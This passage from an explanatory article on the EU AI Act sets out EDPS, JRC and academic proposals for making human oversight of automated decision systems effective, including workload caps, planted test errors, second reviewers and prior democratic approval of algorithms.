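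The simplest condition for effective oversight is enough time. The EDPS advises institutions to cap the workload per shift, give overseers no other tasks while they review, and require breaks after demanding decisions. For a clerk who handles forty files an hour, a cap would probably help more than any training course. It also makes oversight expensive, so employers who bought the software to save money may resist it.

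**Training** has a weaker record, as the Pakistani doctors show. The EDPS recommends that reviewers practise on known failures, and cites research in which people who had seen a system fail during training relied on it less blindly. It also suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's output. Explaining how the software reached its result can help, but it can also make matters worse. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong recommendations did the most damage when they came with short, easily understood explanations.

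**Authority** has to exist in practice as well as on paper. The EDPS wants job descriptions to state that overseers may override the system. It also wants overseers to be able to halt the system without risk of reprisals if they suspect a general fault. A Polish adviser whose manager forbade changes would have needed this authority. The EDPS also tells institutions to look for the causes of a failure in the system and its organisation rather than for a scapegoat, which answers part of Elish's objection.

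Institutions can also test the overseers. Airports already do this with software that inserts fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real luggage at unpredictable moments, then tells the screener whether they spotted the threat. The EDPS suggests planting errors in other systems in the same way, as long as they cannot harm anyone, and measuring how quickly and accurately people react. A bank that did this could replace the invented 40 percent with a measured figure.

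Planted errors work only where everyone agrees on what counts as an error. Whether an X-ray shows a gun has a clear answer, but whether an applicant deserved a job interview may not. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that an overseer who protects applicants' fundamental rights has to apply EU discrimination law, which relies more on context and judges' intuition than on statistics. If the software's provider used a statistical measure of fairness, it is hard to prove that automation bias misled the overseer, because nobody can say for certain what the unbiased decision would have been.

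For such cases, the JRC's researchers want employers and lenders to monitor the decisions that people and software produce together, rather than focus on the individual reviewer, and to check overrides for bias as well as the software. This would have exposed the German participants who marked down Italians despite fair advice. The JRC's announcement, the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), also proposes showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

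The EDPS recommends adding a second reviewer, who judges independently of the first, for decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. If each catches 40 percent of the errors, and the errors one misses are unrelated to those the other misses, together they catch 64 percent. But reviewers with the same training and employer tend to miss the same errors, so the real gain is smaller.

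The most far-reaching proposal, which Green calls institutional oversight, is to decide beforehand whether an agency should use a system at all. The agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It could start using the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved this justification through a democratic process. Adding a human reviewer would not justify using software that violated fundamental rights or was unsuitable for the task.

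The procedure would be slow, and a majority could approve a system that treats a minority badly. The procedure also suits public authorities better than banks, which do not seek voters' approval before buying software. But its central requirement, evidence that the oversight works, would suit private companies too.

Similarly, the EDPS says that if a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harmful results, an institution should fix the problem before putting the system into service. A bank that finds its clerks creating as many errors as they correct would do better to spend their 100 hours on improving the software and hearing refused applicants, such as the woman with the hospital stay, who have information about their cases that the clerks and the software lack.
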